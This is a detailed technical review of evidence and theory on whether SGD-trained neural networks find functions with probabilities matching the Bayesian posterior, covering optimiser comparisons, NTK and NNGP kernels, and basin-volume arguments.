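*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) examines a trained transformer, the language model Pythia 31M. It estimates the probability that randomly drawn parameters would give nearly the same predictions as the trained model. This measures the volume of parameter space around one network. A comparison with training would also require the volumes around other networks that training could produce, and a count of how often training reaches each of them.

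No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of function frequencies with more than two classes, in regression, or with a deep modern network or a transformer. In the nearest recent experiments, which use much simpler tasks, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a fully connected network on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and an approximate Bayesian sampler landed in each one. SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did, and the two matched closely only after a correction for how easily SGD can reach different regions. They chose the scale of that correction by checking how well the predicted distribution fitted SGD's actual one, so some of the match comes from that choice. Their paper also uses small language models and image classifiers, but to study how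 parameters move during training, not how often each solution appears.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by three of the original authors and a new colleague, bears on the idea that weak bias causes disagreement. The team trained fully connected networks on functions with seven true-or-false inputs. They used tanh units, whose outputs flatten out for large inputs, because larger initial weights weaken such a network's preference for simple functions. For each level of complexity, they estimated the posterior from the untrained network and the data, then compared it with the results of 1,000 training runs.

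The prediction captured the main trends for both the strongly and the weakly biased networks. The comparison grouped together all functions of equal complexity, so training and the posterior could agree on how complex the learned function would be and still disagree about which function it is. This result is therefore compatible with the one for random labels. For digits and small colour photographs, the systems were too big for the researchers to calculate the likelihoods, so they argued from the similarity of the overall patterns. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version, still uses the seven-input functions for its direct comparison between Bayesian prediction and training.

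## How much does training add beyond the posterior?

For the same network and data, changing the optimiser or batch size can more than double the average error, although the posterior stays the same. In Mingard and colleagues' digit experiments with CE loss, the average error on the 100 held-out images ranged from 1.02% to 2.67%. Differences of this size are hard to see on a logarithmic scatter plot, so training could add a noticeable bias of its own even if nearly every dot lies close to the diagonal. The paper gives no measure of fit that would limit how large this bias could be.

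### Four optimisers, one posterior

The posterior depends on the network, the distribution of its initial parameters and the training data. Switching optimisers changes none of these, so any difference between the resulting functions must come from training. The comparison also needs only counts of trained networks, so errors in the Gaussian-process approximation can't affect the result.

Mingard and colleagues trained the fully connected network on 10,000 digits with four variants of SGD, using batches of 128. All four adjust each parameter's step size based on the size of its past gradients. Adagrad counts all past gradients equally, so its steps keep shrinking. RMSprop and Adadelta give more weight to recent gradients. Adam does too, and it also averages the gradients themselves, which smooths its path.

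| Optimiser | Error at first perfect fit | Error after overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.74% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

(For overtrained Adagrad, the caption of one plot gives 2.63%, the same as without overtraining. The appendix gives 2.19% in both a caption and the text, so the 2.63% is probably a mistake.)

Adagrad's networks made 2.6 times as many errors as RMSprop's. The difference is only 0.4 orders of magnitude on a logarithmic axis, but it is large in practice. Doubling the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 images lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to 0.89%, and switching from Adam to RMSprop gave about 90% of that improvement without any new data.

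Chance variation between runs can't explain these gaps. If errors on different images are independent, the number of errors per run has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 images, so even 10,000 runs would be enough to estimate the average error rate to within about 0.02 percentage points.

The gaps are much less certain to be the same on other images. If Adam's networks mislabeled each of three hard images 39 percentage points more often than RMSprop's, and the two did equally well on the rest, the difference of 1.18 errors per 100 images would have a standard error of about 0.67 from the choice of images alone. Another 100 digits might show a gap of two errors or almost none. Mingard and colleagues warn that their result does not mean RMSprop is better in general, and that a fair ranking would need other training and test sets and more tuning.

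Adam and Adagrad found functions with very similar probabilities, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. This grouping is unexpected, since Adam is roughly RMSprop with averaged gradients. It also depended on batch size, as Adam with batches of 32 behaved much like RMSprop with batches of 128. The second-order effects therefore don't seem to be fixed properties of each optimiser that one could measure once and add to the posterior.

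### Batch size and learning rate

With CE loss, Adam did better with smaller batches:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Steps per epoch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 313 | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 79 | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 20 | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 20 | 2.14% |

One explanation that Mingard and colleagues cite from earlier work is that larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch, which larger steps can make up for. The last row fits this explanation. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the number of steps per epoch by a factor of four, and quadrupling the learning rate brings the error back to about where it was.

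The stopping rule can give networks trained with small batches more extra steps, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for their lower error. Training ends after the first epoch with a perfect fit, so with batches of 32 a network could take up to 312 further steps after fitting the last image, compared with 19 for batches of 512. Overtraining Adam with batches of 128 for 64 epochs added about 5,000 steps but only lowered the error to 1.74%, well above the 1.13% for batches of 32.

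The plots behind the table show that the tightness of a scatter plot is a poor guide to differences in error. The function probabilities for batches of 128 and 512 correlated more tightly overall when both used the standard learning rate, but the errors differed (2.20% and 2.67%). When batches of 512 used the higher learning rate, the overall correlation was looser but the errors nearly matched. The probabilities of the most common functions, which largely determine the average error, had moved closer together, while those of the rare functions had moved further apart. A logarithmic plot gives a function with a probability of one in 10,000 as much space as one with a probability of 30%, so how tight the fit looks depends mostly on functions that hardly affect the network's performance.

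In another set of experiments, with 200 held-out images, Mingard and colleagues made much larger changes, trying learning rates from a hundredth of the default to eight times the default. The learning rate noticeably affected which functions training found, but the probability of finding a function remained roughly proportional to its posterior probability.

### Better or worse than the posterior

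With MSE loss, researchers can sample the posterior directly, so they can ask whether training does better or worse than the posterior. The answer varies even for the same network, the same number of training images and the same 100 held-out digits:

| Method (MSE loss) | Batch size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 32 | 1.88% |
| Adam | 32 | 1.88% |
| Adam | 128 | 1.22% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 1.14% |
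| Posterior | – | 1.61% |

Here Adam had lower error with the larger batches, the opposite of the trend with CE loss. Mingard and colleagues attribute the improvement to a few functions with high posterior probability and few errors, which training produces even more often than the posterior predicts.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the CE trend because it covers only two batch sizes. SGD and Adam also have exactly the same error with batches of 32, which may be a coincidence or may mean that one set of results appears under both names. If the 1.88% belongs to SGD, the comparison between batch sizes mixes two optimisers. However, the experiment with 50 held-out images is consistent with the reversal, since SGD used batches of 128 and did better than the posterior.

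If the reversal is real, the argument that small-batch noise drives SGD towards better solutions is incomplete, because the same change in batch size helps with one loss and hurts with the other. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the form of the loss and the amount of noise both matter, and that correlations in the noise may matter too.

The gap between training and the posterior was largest with little data. Labels on the plots for Adagrad and MSE loss give these average errors:

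| Training images | Adagrad | Posterior | Posterior ÷ Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.68% | 5.29% | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.24% | 1.98% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.14% | 1.61% | 1.4 |

With 1,000 images, Adagrad made half as many errors as the posterior. This may be the paper's best evidence that training can improve on the posterior by more than a trivial amount. The shrinking ratio also fits the trend Pakman and colleagues found with much smaller training sets.

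But Adagrad's advantage with MSE loss does not extend to gradient-based training in general. With 1,000 images and CE loss, Adam had an error of 6.65%, compared with 5.29% for the MSE posterior. Part of that difference may come from the loss, since the MSE posterior is not the exact counterpart of a network trained with CE. Still, the two training methods' errors differ by a factor of 2.5, with the posterior's in between, so it would be hard to attribute both results to a single bias that gradient descent adds to the posterior.

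### Training past a perfect fit

One reader on the Alignment Forum wondered whether longer training would look less like random sampling, because the optimiser's peculiarities would have more steps in which to affect the result. The overtraining experiments are a limited test of this idea, and with CE loss Mingard and colleagues found the opposite. Overtraining slightly raised the probability of the function with the fewest errors and clearly reduced the scatter of the dots over the whole range of probabilities. They suggest that extra training brings the optimiser closer to its long-run behaviour, which may resemble the posterior more than its behaviour when it first fits the data perfectly.

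If this explanation is right, the scatter in the ordinary experiments partly reflects when training stopped. With MSE loss, however, Mingard and colleagues saw very similar agreement for Adagrad with and without overtraining.

The optimisers still produced different distributions after overtraining, even though each one's plot showed less scatter. Adagrad made more than twice as many errors as RMSprop (2.19% against 1.01%), so they can't both match the posterior. Much longer training might close the gap, or each optimiser might settle on its own distribution. The extra 64 epochs come to about 5,000 steps, too few to tell which.

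### The missing measure of fit

The Alignment Forum commenter who had asked why the experiments used a test set also objected that many of the plots show large departures from equality, and that the paper has no statistical measure of how well the probabilities match. A strong correlation shows that the architecture contributes a bias, but not that SGD contributes none. To show that, one would have to account for the posterior and then show that the remaining bias is small. The commenter thought the paper's conclusion plausible but did not find that analysis in the paper.

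After hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, the commenter came to think that the vast majority of the inductive bias comes from the prior, based on a rough estimate from plots in *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*. Functions with a posterior probability above about 10^-10 typically have an error of around 5%, and SGD mostly finds functions above that level. If SGD added no bias, its error should also be around 5%, which is roughly what the plots show. The commenter noted that the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small contribution from SGD.

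The first step is roughly right. In the simplified calculation for the main experiment, the perfect labeling has a probability of about 20%, and each extra error makes a labeling 61 times less probable. A labeling with five errors therefore has a probability of about 2 × 10^-10, close to the commenter's reading of the plot.

But 5% is the error at the edge of this group of functions, and most of the posterior probability lies well inside it. The posterior's average error is 1.61%, so the estimate predicts only that SGD's error should be no more than about 5%. Every optimiser and batch size in the tables for 10,000 images meets that limit, including Adagrad at 2.63% and RMSprop at 1.02%, so the estimate can't detect an optimiser effect of the size that Mingard and colleagues measured.

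It can exclude something much bigger. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training set would get about 50% of the held-out images wrong. If the posterior had an error of 30% or 40% and SGD brought it down to 2%, the optimiser would deserve most of the credit for generalisation. The posterior's low error rules this out for the digits, at least if the Gaussian process describes the real network well. (Sampling random networks directly is another way to test this.)

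The optimiser's contribution looks small or large depending on the comparison. Using the posterior instead of guessing removes about 48 errors per 100 images. Using the best optimiser in the tables instead of the posterior removes about 0.6 more, which is just over 1% of the total improvement but more than a third of the errors the posterior still makes. The 48 matters more for explaining why neural networks generalise at all, but the 0.6 matters when deciding whether a network is reliable enough to use.

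The estimate shows that the posterior's bias would be *sufficient* to produce SGD's accuracy, but SGD might reach a similar accuracy for other reasons. Agreement on individual functions is supposed to rule this out, since two unrelated biases would probably favour different functions. Another critic of the work found this agreement unconvincing, because the held-out images come from the same distribution that both methods had learned to fit. Two accurate classifiers will both label the easy images correctly, and they may both mislabel an image that looks like the wrong digit. A useful control would be to compare SGD with an accurate classifier that is not based on a neural network. If their probabilities matched as well as those of SGD and the posterior, the agreement between SGD and the posterior would be weak evidence about where SGD's bias comes from.

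### What hundreds of dots can show

Errors on different images are nearly independent, so the 913 shared functions in the main experiment provide far fewer than 913 separate confirmations. Independence also means the scatter plot can look excellent even when training has a clear bias, though Mingard and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

Suppose only three held-out images are ever mislabelled. Under the posterior, their error rates are 50% for image A, 20% for B and 5% for C. Under SGD, they are 60%, 25% and 5%. If errors are independent, the eight possible functions have these probabilities:

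| Images mislabelled | Posterior | SGD | SGD ÷ posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 28.5% | 0.75 |
| A | 38.0% | 42.75% | 1.13 |
| B | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.00 |
| A and B | 9.5% | 14.25% | 1.50 |
| C | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| A and C | 2.0% | 2.25% | 1.13 |
| B and C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.50 |

For each of the eight functions, the probabilities under SGD and the posterior agree within a factor of 1.5, and the logarithms of these probabilities have a correlation of 0.99. On the kind of plot that Mingard and colleagues use, the dots would lie almost on the diagonal. Yet SGD makes 0.90 errors on average and the posterior makes 0.75, so SGD makes 20% more errors, compared with 17% more in the main experiment.

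The last four ratios in the table repeat the first four because image C has the same error rate under both methods. Functions that mislabel C therefore add dots to the plot but no information about A and B.

Dots far from the diagonal can be redundant in the same way. If SGD mislabelled C only 0.5% of the time, all four functions that get C wrong would become ten times less probable. Half the dots in the plot would move away from the diagonal because of a single image, although SGD's average number of errors would fall only from 0.90 to 0.855. Counting those dots as separate failures would overstate the disagreement.

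A better summary is the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two methods give to any set of functions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no functions in common. To calculate it, one adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and divides by two:

TV = ½ Σ |P_SGD(f|S) − P_B(f|S)|

In the example, the distance is 0.10. Common functions affect this distance more than rare ones do, unlike on a logarithmic plot, but it still doesn't show whether the differences make the network more or less accurate. Comparing the error rates image by image would also show that.

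Mingard and colleagues have the counts needed for this calculation but don't report the result. The shared mass still gives a minimum, because the distance can't be smaller than the difference between the probabilities that the two methods give to the shared functions. In the main experiment, these are 97.70% and 99.96%, so the distance is at least 0.02. With 20% of the training labels randomised, they are 24.3% and 99.3%, so the distance is at least 0.75. Both figures come from finite samples, which can miss functions by chance and make the distance look larger than it is. The two experiments clearly differ, but a minimum of 0.02 isn't enough to determine how close the match is in the main experiment.

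### When errors are not independent

The digit experiment tested independence only for functions common enough to measure. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports a much larger test, in which Keller Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. For one pair of test images, 36.2% of the networks labelled the first correctly and 60.7% labelled the second correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of all possible pairs of the 10,000 test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

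Independence also predicts how much test error should vary between runs. If image i has error rate ε_i and there are n images, the variance should be

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Any variance beyond this comes from errors that tend to occur in the same runs. For networks trained for 64 epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145%, and Jordan observed 0.149%.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derived a simpler formula, in which the variance is roughly the average error divided by 2n. It was very accurate on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. The derivation assumes that the networks as a group are well calibrated, so that among images that 30% of them call a cat, about 30% are cats. Combined with independence, the formula implies that a typical error falls on an image that about half the networks get wrong. If the same holds for the digits, SGD's average of 1.88 errors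 corresponds to about four such images. This estimate is rough, because 100 images are a small sample and the formula describes an average over many test sets.

After only four epochs of training, independence no longer held. The predicted standard deviation was 0.22%, but the observed one was 0.56%, because some networks made fewer errors than others across the whole test set. A higher learning rate had a similar effect on fully trained networks. Doubling it from 0.5, the best value, to 1.0 raised the standard deviation only from 0.148% to 0.168%, but by Jordan's estimate the variance in the networks' true quality became five times as large.

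This could matter for the digit experiments, because Mingard and colleagues normally stop training at the first perfect fit. If a small share of their runs produced generally poor networks, those runs would end in many different rare functions, each with several errors. This could be another reason why about 23,000 SGD runs ended in functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Slightly higher error rates on many easy images could have the same effect without any correlation between errors. To help tell the two explanations apart, one could check whether errors on different images occur together in those 23,000 runs more often than independence predicts.

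Unfamiliar inputs can also make errors on different images depend on each other. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034% for ordinary photographs but 0.257% for sketches of the same kinds of object. Comparing error rates image by image would miss some of the differences between networks on the sketches, because it ignores which errors occur together. Counting whole functions would capture this, so it would reveal more on the sketches than it does on the digits. However, networks also make more errors on such inputs, which makes it harder to see the same function twice.

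## Why would gradient descent follow the posterior at all?

Each run of gradient descent starts at one random point and moves downhill, rather than drawing random parameters and testing them against the training set. It therefore isn't obvious why training should produce a function about as often as random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues don't expect this of an arbitrary learner. For models that are linear in their parameters, however, the match is exact, and the short proof also covers a very wide network if training changes only the last layer. In the digit experiments, training changed every layer, and only a rough argument about volumes covers that case.

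### The exact case

A model is linear in its parameters if its output is a weighted sum of fixed features:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The features φ can be arbitrarily complicated, but training changes only the weights w. Suppose each weight starts at a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The starting function f₀ is then a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel k(x, x′) is the sum of φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over all features.

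Now run gradient descent on the squared error. Each step changes the weights by some combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weights never move in a direction that would leave all the training outputs unchanged. If there are more features than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data, and gradient descent ends at the one closest to its start. The final function is

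f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets, and K for the table of kernel values between training inputs. The last bracket holds the starting function's errors on the training set. Training corrects the output at x by a weighted sum of these errors, and training inputs that resemble x generally get more weight.

To see why this is a posterior sample, split the result into two parts:

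f∞(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)]

The part before the bracket is the same in every run and equals the posterior mean. The bracket is f₀(x) minus its best prediction given the starting outputs on the training set. The bracket's variance is therefore the uncertainty about f(x) that remains when the training outputs are known exactly. Across many random starts, the final functions follow the Gaussian-process posterior with no noise in the targets.

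In the earlier example with one training point and one test point, the two outputs start with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the training target is 1. If a run starts with an output of 0.5 at the training point and 0.1 at the test point, training raises the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the test output ends at 0.5. Over many runs, the final test output has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, exactly the values Bayes' rule gives.

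Matthews and colleagues called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" in a 2017 workshop paper. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the idea to work by Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh describe the two changes needed to sample from a posterior with noisy targets. Each run adds random noise to the targets and penalises the weights for moving away from their starting values.

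The formula contains neither the batch size nor the learning rate. With small batches, each step is still a combination of training feature vectors, so if SGD reaches an exact fit, it reaches the same one as full gradient descent from the same starting point. SGD's noise therefore doesn't contribute to the match. For real networks, Mingard and colleagues cite studies in which full gradient descent, when it converged, generalised about as well as SGD. They infer that any large bias in the optimiser must be present without the noise.

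Adam and other optimisers that rescale each parameter's steps separately can move the weights in other directions, so the proof doesn't cover them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* suggests that such optimisers often generalise worse because they partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. The digit experiments give this suggestion little support. With MSE loss, Adagrad's average error after overtraining was 1.53%, compared with 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD without overtraining.

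A neural network becomes a linear model if you freeze every layer except the last at its random starting values. The outputs of the last hidden layer are then fixed features, and their kernel becomes the NNGP kernel as the network grows infinitely wide. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) concludes that training only the last layer on squared error draws exact samples from the NNGP posterior. P_SGD and P_B would therefore be equal for such a network if it were trained until its outputs reached their targets. But the earlier layers would learn nothing, and few people train networks this way.

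### Training every layer

Lee and colleagues also studied training that changes all the layers. They proved that, for a small enough learning rate, a very wide network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation around the starting parameters. Each parameter moves very little, but there are so many that together they change the output enough to fit the data.

The approximation is linear in the parameters, so the earlier argument almost applies. The features are now the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter, and their kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

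Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

The parameters of the last layer contribute exactly the NNGP kernel k to this sum. The earlier layers contribute the rest. After training, the function is

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of NTK values between training inputs. Only the kernel in the correction has changed. The starting function f₀ is still the output of an untrained network, so its covariance is still k.

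This mismatch is what breaks the proof. Write A(x) for Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹, the weights that training gives to the errors on the training set. Lee and colleagues' formulas for the outputs of many trained networks are then

mean = A(x) y

covariance = k(x, x′) + A(x) K A(x′)ᵀ − A(x) k(X, x′) − k(x, X) A(x′)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a row into a column. If A(x) were k(x, X)K⁻¹, these would simplify to the mean and covariance of the NNGP posterior. With the NTK they generally don't, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. A possible exception is when the two kernels are multiples of each other, as in a network without biases whose units pass their inputs on unchanged.

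One can work out the size of the difference for an infinitely wide network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. Take two inputs of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, and scale the weights so that the output at each has variance 1 before training. The correlation between the outputs is then 0.609. The NTK is 2 for each input with itself and 0.942 between them, a ratio of only 0.471. If training fits a target of 1 at one input, the output at the other has these properties:

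| | Mean | Variance | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the last layer only (NNGP posterior) | 0.609 | 0.629 | 77.9% |
| Training all layers | 0.471 | 0.648 | 72.1% |
| Posterior with the NTK as prior kernel | 0.471 | 1.556 | 64.7% |

Training all layers gives functions with the same mean as a posterior based on the NTK, but much less variance. As He and colleagues explain, the starting function lacks the variance corresponding to the earlier layers' share of the NTK. They add to each network a random function that has exactly the missing variance and that training can't change. In the limit of infinite width, each trained network is then an exact sample from the posterior in the last row. That posterior still differs from the one Mingard and colleagues use, because its prior is not the distribution of functions that ordinary untrained networks compute.

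The difference matters for measuring uncertainty with groups of networks, one of the uses that Mingard and colleagues propose. At infinite width, as He and colleagues proved, their modified networks make more conservative predictions than ordinary ones. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that a group of ordinary networks does not accurately approximate the posterior.

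Under the linear approximation, gradient descent samples from the Bayesian posterior when only the last layer changes, or with a modification like that of He and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues write that the approximation can be used to prove that gradient descent samples from the posterior, but this is too strong as a description of ordinary training.

The numerical outputs can still be fairly similar. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units on 128 examples, and measured their outputs on blends of two training images. The mean and spread of the outputs closely followed the NTK formulas throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar but "noticeably different". Numerical outputs can differ in this way without changing many labels.

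### The NTK on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the NTK predicts which functions training produces on the main digit task. They compared a million SGD runs with ten million samples from the NTK distribution and ten million from the Gaussian process.

| | NTK | Gaussian process | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.69% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| Probability on functions that the NTK found | 100% | 77.5% | 65.8% |

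The average errors are close, but about 342,000 of the million SGD runs ended in functions that never appeared among the NTK samples. In the main experiment, the functions found with the Gaussian process accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability. SGD was therefore closer to the Gaussian process, which involves no gradients, than to the NTK, which is the theory of gradient descent.

Too few samples can't explain why these functions are missing from the NTK samples. A function missing from ten million samples likely has a probability below three in ten million, and SGD found some of the missing functions far more often than that. The disagreement may still come from only a few images. If the Gaussian process gave one image its less common label 22.5% of the time and the NTK almost never did, every function with that label would be missing from the NTK samples, and that image alone would account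 for the 22.5% that the NTK misses. Mingard and colleagues report that the NTK strongly favours one function with two errors, whereas the most common function under SGD and the Gaussian process has one error, so the methods probably disagree about the usual label of at least one hard image.

Mingard and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that it may come from the NTK's infinitesimal learning rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the learning rate doesn't affect where gradient descent ends in a linear model, as long as the steps are small enough for it to converge. Lee and colleagues' theorem also holds for steps of ordinary size below a threshold. Larger steps could change the final function only by taking the network outside the range where the linear approximation works, so that its features change during training.

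The digit network may have been outside that range for other reasons too. Lee and colleagues found that the approximation improves with width and gets worse with more training data. Several of their closest comparisons used at most 256 examples and layers of at least 2,048 units, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 examples and layers of 1,024. (Lee and colleagues did also find strong agreement for a wide image classifier trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.)

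The formulas make the missing functions harder to explain. The weights k(x, X)K⁻¹ give the best linear prediction of f₀(x) from the starting outputs on the training set. Any other weights, including the NTK's, leave at least as much variance, as in the table for two inputs. So the NTK's output on each image should vary at least as much as under the noise-free NNGP posterior. The output could still cross zero less often if its mean were further from zero.

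Another possible explanation is that neither SGD nor the Gaussian process has to fit the training targets exactly. The Gaussian process allows for noise with a variance of 0.002, and SGD stops as soon as every output has the right sign. If the NTK samples describe infinitely long training, as the formulas above do, they must match every target exactly. This shared tolerance for error could make SGD and the Gaussian process more alike for a reason that has little to do with Bayesian inference. However, Adagrad with MSE loss agreed about equally well with the posterior whether or not training continued after the first perfect fit, which is some evidence against this explanation. Lee and colleagues also give the NTK formulas for any finite training time, so one could test the idea by stopping the theoretical network at the same training error as the real ones.

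### Noise and long training

The NTK and the NNGP can both describe the same network, at different times in training. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, studied wide networks trained by gradient descent with a little random noise and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. At first the gradient dominates, and the training error falls quickly, as the NTK describes. Once the error is low, the gradient becomes as weak as the noise and the weight decay. The parameters then wander slowly among settings that fit the data, and the distribution of functions approaches the NNGP posterior.

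The wandering takes much longer than the fitting. Its time scale is σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the prior over parameters and T is the noise level. With σ² = 1 and T = 0.001, the wandering takes about 1,000 units of time, while the initial fit takes roughly one. In between, test error can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The published version, *Unified theoretical framework for wide neural network learning dynamics* (2025), describes the same two phases.

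This theory resolves the conflict between the two kernels but makes the digit result harder to explain. Mingard and colleagues normally stop training at the first perfect fit, which should be near the end of the fast phase. Their networks should therefore resemble the NTK, but they resemble the NNGP. Slow wandering can't have produced this agreement if training stopped before it could happen. Mingard and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that comparisons with physical systems in equilibrium may hold only on prohibitively long time scales.

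According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), taking width, training time and noise to their limits in different orders can lead to the NTK, the NNGP kernel or kernels that adapt to the data. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) adds that removing the noise and then training forever need not give the same result as training forever with noise and then letting the noise shrink to zero, because even very weak noise will eventually carry a run out of a region of parameter space where it could otherwise stay permanently. A digit network that trains for a limited number of epochs is in neither limit, so none of these results predicts its function probabilities without further assumptions.

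### Large volumes and large basins

Mingard and colleagues define a function's *basin volume* as the prior-weighted volume of the parameter settings that compute it. They argue that if basin volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of the functions' basins of attraction should roughly follow them. This explanation doesn't rely on infinite width or long training.

Suppose function A has a million times the volume of function B, but gradient descent is biased towards B by a factor of 100. Training still finds A 10,000 times as often as B. If A has only ten times the volume of B, the same bias makes training find B ten times as often as A. The function with more volume is found more often only if the difference in volume is large enough to outweigh the optimiser's bias.

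Mingard and colleagues note that this intuition is common in the study of energy landscapes, which describe how molecules and other physical systems settle into stable states. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2017), who argued that networks that generalise well have much larger basins of attraction than those that don't.

They find a closer analogy in evolution. An RNA molecule is a chain of chemical units that folds into a shape, and many more sequences fold into some shapes than into others. Schaper and Louis's (2014) theory of the "arrival of the frequent" predicts that an evolving population reaches a shape with a probability roughly proportional to the share of random sequences that fold into it. A better shape may never appear if very few sequences produce it. Dingle and colleagues found in 2015 that random sampling also predicts which shapes occur in natural RNA. In the analogy, sequences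 correspond to parameter settings and shapes to functions. The theory concerns which shape evolution reaches first, so it doesn't require equilibrium. It therefore suits networks whose training stops at the first perfect fit.

The analogy with evolution is weakest on the main question, which is why a directed search should find functions in the same proportions as an undirected one. Mutations occur without regard to the shape they will produce, so we would expect common shapes to turn up first. Gradient descent, however, computes which way to move. Mingard and colleagues call the analogy intriguing and say it needs further exploration.

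The argument about volumes also assumes that the optimiser's bias towards particular functions is weak compared with the differences in volume, which isn't guaranteed in a space with so many dimensions. The digit network has about 1.9 million parameters. If one function's basin of attraction were 0.01% wider along every dimension than its volume suggests, the effect would multiply to a factor of about 10^82. Posterior probabilities in the digit experiment covered about 200 orders of magnitude, so a distortion of 82 orders of magnitude would not be negligible. The measured probabilities show no distortion this large among the common functions, but the argument about volumes doesn't explain why.

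Differences of hundreds of orders of magnitude could explain why SGD finds only functions from the tiny group with high posterior probability, but they don't explain why the agreement is so close within this group. The probabilities there cover only about five orders of magnitude in the main experiment, and SGD still follows them, which Mingard and colleagues find striking. Part of the reason may be that a few hard images determine most of these probabilities. The NTK and NNGP kernels come from the same architecture and may give largely the same measure of which training images a hard image resembles. The same images would then tend to be hard for both gradient descent and the posterior, even though the proof of exact sampling fails.

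SGD stops near the edge of the zero-error region, but this may matter less than it seems, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region can lie near its surface. In a ball with 1.9 million dimensions, all but about six billionths of the volume lies in the outer 0.001% of the radius. Skalse has suggested that this is why training past the first perfect fit changes the probabilities so little. However, the zero-error region is not a ball, so its volume may not be concentrated in this way. Even if it is, SGD might reach some parts of the surface much more easily than others.

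*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes a weaker claim that allows for some of these problems. According to the paper, training real networks is unlikely to sample exactly from the posterior over parameters, partly because SGD does not follow the posterior density on small scales within a basin. Its *basin volume hypothesis* requires only that the total probability of ending in each low-error region be proportional to the region's prior volume. This would be enough for P_SGD and P_B to agree if each region corresponded to one function. The hypothesis still assumes that the optimiser does not favour some regions over others of equal volume.

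### When the match should fail

If the argument about volumes is right, trained networks should match the posterior less closely when it favours some functions only slightly over others. Mingard and colleagues got results consistent with this when they randomised a fifth of the training labels. But changing the labels also changes the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bias's strength.

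Deep tanh networks allow a cleaner test, because large initial weights weaken their bias without any change to the data. ReLU networks don't have such a regime. Mingard and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the correlation between SGD and the posterior might start to disappear in tanh networks with large initial weights. The 2023 follow-up on tanh networks compared only levels of complexity, so it leaves open whether SGD and the posterior stop matching on individual functions.

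The match also depends on where training starts. Skalse grants that it fails if every parameter starts at zero. In a ReLU network with hidden layers, every hidden unit then outputs zero, and the gradient is zero for every weight. Only the output unit's bias can change, so the network gives every image the same output. It cannot learn to separate even digits from odd ones, so there is no P_SGD to compare with the posterior.

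Even in the exact case, gradient descent samples from the posterior only when its random starts match the prior, because all the variation between runs comes from f₀. A linear model that starts at zero can still learn, but every run ends at the same function, the posterior mean. If the starting weights had half the standard deviation that the prior assumes, the final functions would have the right mean but only half the posterior's standard deviation.

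## Does the agreement hold when finite networks are sampled directly?

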